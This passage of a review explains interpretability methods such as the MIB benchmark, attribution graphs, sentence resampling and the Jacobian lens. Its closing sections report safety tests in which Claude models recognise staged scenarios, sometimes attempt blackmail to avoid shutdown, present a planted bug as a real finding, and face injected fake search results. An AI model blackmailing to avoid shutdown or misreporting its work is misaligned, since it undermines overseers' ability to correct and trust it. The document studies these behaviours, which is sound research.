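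Another remedy is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA for rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, and Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree, but they couldn't find a formal justification. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. And if a model stores a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, a test limited to rotations will miss it.

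Researchers who used probes had the same argument several years earlier. A simple probe might miss information, while a complex one might learn to work out the answer on its own. They never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

### Models with a known circuit

The most direct way to test a method is to use it on a model whose workings we already know. Models compiled from human-written programs are convenient for this, but they rarely have the interaction found in trained models. *MIB* instead trained a transformer to do name completion with a circuit chosen in advance, then measured how well different methods ranked the model's connections. The score is the probability that a random connection in the circuit ranks above a random one outside it.

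| Method for ranking connections | Score |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, applied to activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, with values from a matched prompt | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, applied to inputs | 0.71 |
| Similarity between what one part writes and the next part reads (no interventions) | 0.71 |
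| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than chance and worse than attribution patching, which only estimates it. *MIB* offers two possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and patching one connection at a time can poorly predict what happens when many change together. The second reason should also affect attribution patching, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. The random ranking should have scored about 0.5, so small differences in the table probably mean little. The results also cover only one model and one task.

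### Results on a shared benchmark

Nobody knows the right circuit for an ordinary language model, so the main part of *MIB* compares methods by how well their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. It fixes the prompts, the replacement values and the quantity of interest, which removes many of the choices that make faithfulness scores unstable. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, it defines faithfulness as

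$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between two answers' logits and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

*MIB* calculates this for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the model's connections, and summarises the results with two averages. The *performance ratio* is the average faithfulness, which should be high if the goal is to find components that help the model. The *circuit-model distance* is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, which should be low if the goal is to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

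*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from November 2025, after three teams submitted eight new methods for finding circuits. The table compares three of these with the best earlier method on name completion.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Performance, GPT-2 | Performance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
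| Averaging the scores of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Dropping connections whose effect changes sign between samples, with other improvements to selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

A performance ratio of 2.43 means that the circuits favored the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits can't also have a distance near 0, so the two halves of the table must describe different selections of components. Distances were already so small that the new methods could hardly reduce them. Scoring whole paths worked well in GPT-2 and badly in Qwen-2.5, which is a good reason not to judge a method on one model.

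These scores don't show what a component computes. *MIB* has a separate set of tests for that, which use IIA. In the original results, DAS usually did best, as we might expect from a method that learns from the algorithm's answers. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

The table gives the IIA, averaged across layers, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One of the new methods adds a simple curve to DAS during training, and the other adds a small neural network.

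| Variable | DAS | DAS with a curve | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| A city's country | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| A city's language | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 77% | not submitted | 81% |
| The carry in two-digit addition | 54% | 53% | not submitted |

Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible method may find variables that the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues showed. They call for more checks before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model. On facts about cities, the small network did no better than the simple curve. This is slightly reassuring, because a mapping that computed the answer itself, in place of the model, should do better with more flexibility.

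The carry is the hardest variable to interpret. A component with no influence would score about 25% on these pairs. Gemma 2, which reads numbers one digit at a time, averaged 31% with DAS. Llama 3.1, which reads a two-digit number as a single token, reached 65% in its best layer. The models may add numbers without carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A more flexible mapping might raise the score in either case.

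## What have these measures shown about decisions of large language models?

*MIB* tests algorithms that researchers chose in advance, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one. A bad score doesn't show how the model gets its answers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start instead from one answer to one prompt and work backwards to find what produced it. They call the result an *attribution graph*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

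### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen and colleagues first train a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*, which is only a rough copy of the original. The best copy of an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

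To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that it reproduces the original run exactly. They add back whatever the features got wrong on that prompt, as *error nodes*, and hold the attention weights and the scaling of the vectors at their original values. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, in which an earlier feature s contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to a later feature t. Here $a_s$ is the activation of s, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of the direct connections from s to t. This is the gradient × activation score again, but here it gives the direct effect exactly, because everything nonlinear between the two features stays fixed.

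A feature can also act through other features. To measure this indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues convert each feature's inputs into shares of its total input, ignoring whether an input raises or lowers the feature, and multiply the shares along each route. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 60% of its input from features for Texas, which get half of theirs from features for Dallas. The Dallas features then have a 30% influence on the "Austin" feature along this route. Their total influence is the sum over all routes.

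### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. In one, the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other route was a memorised link between Dallas and Austin that skipped Texas.

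The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also found features for California by running the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

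These results support the claim that the model has an intermediate step between the city and the capital, and that later steps can use it to choose the answer. They don't show how much the model's normal answer depended on that step, because the California features might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that usually relied on the shortcut. The sizes of the suppression effects don't show this either, because Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their normal values, which does more than remove their contribution.

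The names of the steps depend on how the researchers interpreted the features. They labelled each feature based on texts that activate it and grouped similar features by hand, although they chose the groups before measuring any effects.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they don't show how often the model reasons in these ways.

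Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and they carry a substantial part of the computation. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The rest started at error nodes. In another test, they used scrambled spelling to ask a model for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

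Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't explain how the model selects information through attention. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature active just after "(B)", but not how the model used attention to select 1945. Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed in their intervention experiments too, so those experiments couldn't reveal effects that depend on a change in attention.

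The graphs also include only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph unless someone adds them.

Within these limits, the scores predict the effects of interventions fairly well. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. However, when the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and the original model, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers.

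### Adding without carrying

The graph for 36 + 59 suggests one reason why a test for carrying might fail. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they promote sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the sum at about 92, and the two groups together lead to 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

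The researchers could also check their labels for addition features, because they could record each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text, such as labelling a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. Labels are probably less reliable for subjects such as refusal, where researchers can't check them against every possible case.

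### Resampling a sentence of written reasoning

An attribution graph explains one token, but many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a written sentence is also an intermediate computation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences influence the final answer. They mainly studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

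An earlier method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This can miss a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the model can't give the right answer until it has finished the calculation. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue. To measure a sentence's influence, they:

1. keep everything up to and including the sentence, and have the model finish the solution 100 times;
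2. go back to just before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times;
3. discard continuations from the second set that begin with a sentence of similar meaning;
4. compare the final answers in the two sets.

The score, *counterfactual importance*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $S$ is the original sentence, $T$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the answers with and without $S$. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 90% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The score is then about 0.74 bits. A sentence that lowered the rate from 50% to 10% would have the same score, because the divergence doesn't show whether the sentence helped.

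The model might have written the replacement sentences itself, so the method avoids the unnatural internal states that many activation patches produce. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt, such as those beginning "Wait", had higher scores than sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations. When the model instead had to answer immediately, calculations had the highest scores.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it started converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of this sentence.

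### When later sentences restore the content

A sentence can matter a great deal and still get a low score if the model writes the same thing later. Suppose the model can solve a problem only by converting to decimal. If the sentence proposing the conversion is removed, the model still has the idea later in 90% of runs, so accuracy falls by only 10%, although the answer depends entirely on the idea. The income check under rule A has a similar problem, but with a language model the backup may not exist until the model writes it.

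Filtering by meaning doesn't solve this, because it applies only to the replacement sentence, not to later ones. We could discard every continuation in which the idea returns, but the rest might be unusual in other ways, for example because the model was already confused. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully dealt with answers that several lines of reasoning could each produce, and didn't formally examine error correction.

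They also left the text unchanged and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence. This measures the sentence's direct effect on each later sentence, but later tokens can still get its content from another sentence that repeats it. The results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. We wouldn't expect close agreement, because resampling also includes indirect effects, and blocking attention creates conditions that did not occur in training.

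Resampling supports the claim that writing a particular sentence at a particular point changed which answers the model was likely to give. The finding about planning and doubt also depends on labels that another language model assigned. Neither method shows that the written reasoning includes everything the model relied on.

### Swapping concepts that the model doesn't write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that newer Claude models use without writing them down. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. The researchers looked for internal representations with a similar role, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

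Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. To find these directions, they average slopes over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. The matrix that converts final vectors into token scores then gives one direction per token. Averaging over prompts separates what an activation generally leads the model to say from its effect in one context.

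Researchers can use the directions to read an activation, by listing the tokens whose directions are strongest in it, or to change the activation. For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in its activations and left the rest unchanged, the completion became "6".

On 50 prompts that each require one unstated step, like the Dallas prompt, the swap produced the predicted answer on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap works only because the "spider" direction already contains some of "8".

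To test whether these directions have a special role, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split each representation into a part that a few lens directions can reproduce, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. The table gives results for 90 prompts.

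| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part that lens directions reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the other part held at its original value | 6% |

So the smaller part of the representation had most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests the larger part affects the answer mainly by changing the smaller one in later layers.

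### The same concept with and without influence

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They found the same pattern across eight passages in various languages, even though the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. A concept can therefore be present and easy to read in both tasks but affect the model's decision in only one.

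Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on problems with an unstated step fell to near zero at the highest setting, while it barely changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The model did better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because written steps reduce the need to hold intermediate results internally.

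### Recognising a test

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's emails. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before any intervention, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails, so the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

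The fall from 71% to 3% is partly a result of the method, because the lens defines these directions by their effect on what the model says. The blackmail attempts are better evidence that the directions affect how the model behaves in this scenario. Whether this is because the directions represent awareness of being tested depends on how we interpret words like "fake". Even without these directions, the model declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds.

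Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it without asking for reflections. In one test, the model has to write a progress report for an agent that has failed to find a software bug and has planted one. A score of 1 means the model presents the fake bug as real, and 0 means it admits the fabrication. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. So the removal seems to have undone most of the training's effect without making the model less honest in general.

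In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the corresponding directions raised it to 0.23. The same removal also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase may come from the removal itself.

### Explanations based on reading alone

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the developer's report on how it tested the model. An automated auditor told the model to search for anything it was curious about, then returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. While it read the results, the strongest words in the lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The researchers conclude that the model left the results out because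 it recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a reading of the activations, and the Spanish passages show that a concept can appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. One test would be to remove the "injection" direction and related ones, then check whether the model mentions the results.

The word "fake" also appeared when Opus 4.6 planted a bug and presented it as a discovery during a safety audit before its release. Depending on the context, the researchers interpreted the word as a sign that the model recognized a staged test, false search results, or its own dishonesty. If the direction has all these uses in Sonnet 4.5, removing it in the blackmail test may have weakened more than the model's recognition of a test.

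A word's absence from the lens's output is also weak evidence that the model did not use that concept. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve the lens's directions.

### Outside checks

Anthropic's researchers ran the experiments with attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens on the company's own models. Outsiders can't repeat them without access to those models' activations, but they can try the methods on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides open-source software for making attribution graphs, though Anthropic released it and Ameisen and Lindsey are among its authors. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

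Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the workspace research, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the report was still changing during their exchanges with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful scrutiny, but it isn't an independent repetition of the interventions. Even a successful repetition on an open model wouldn't confirm why Claude declined to blackmail an executive.
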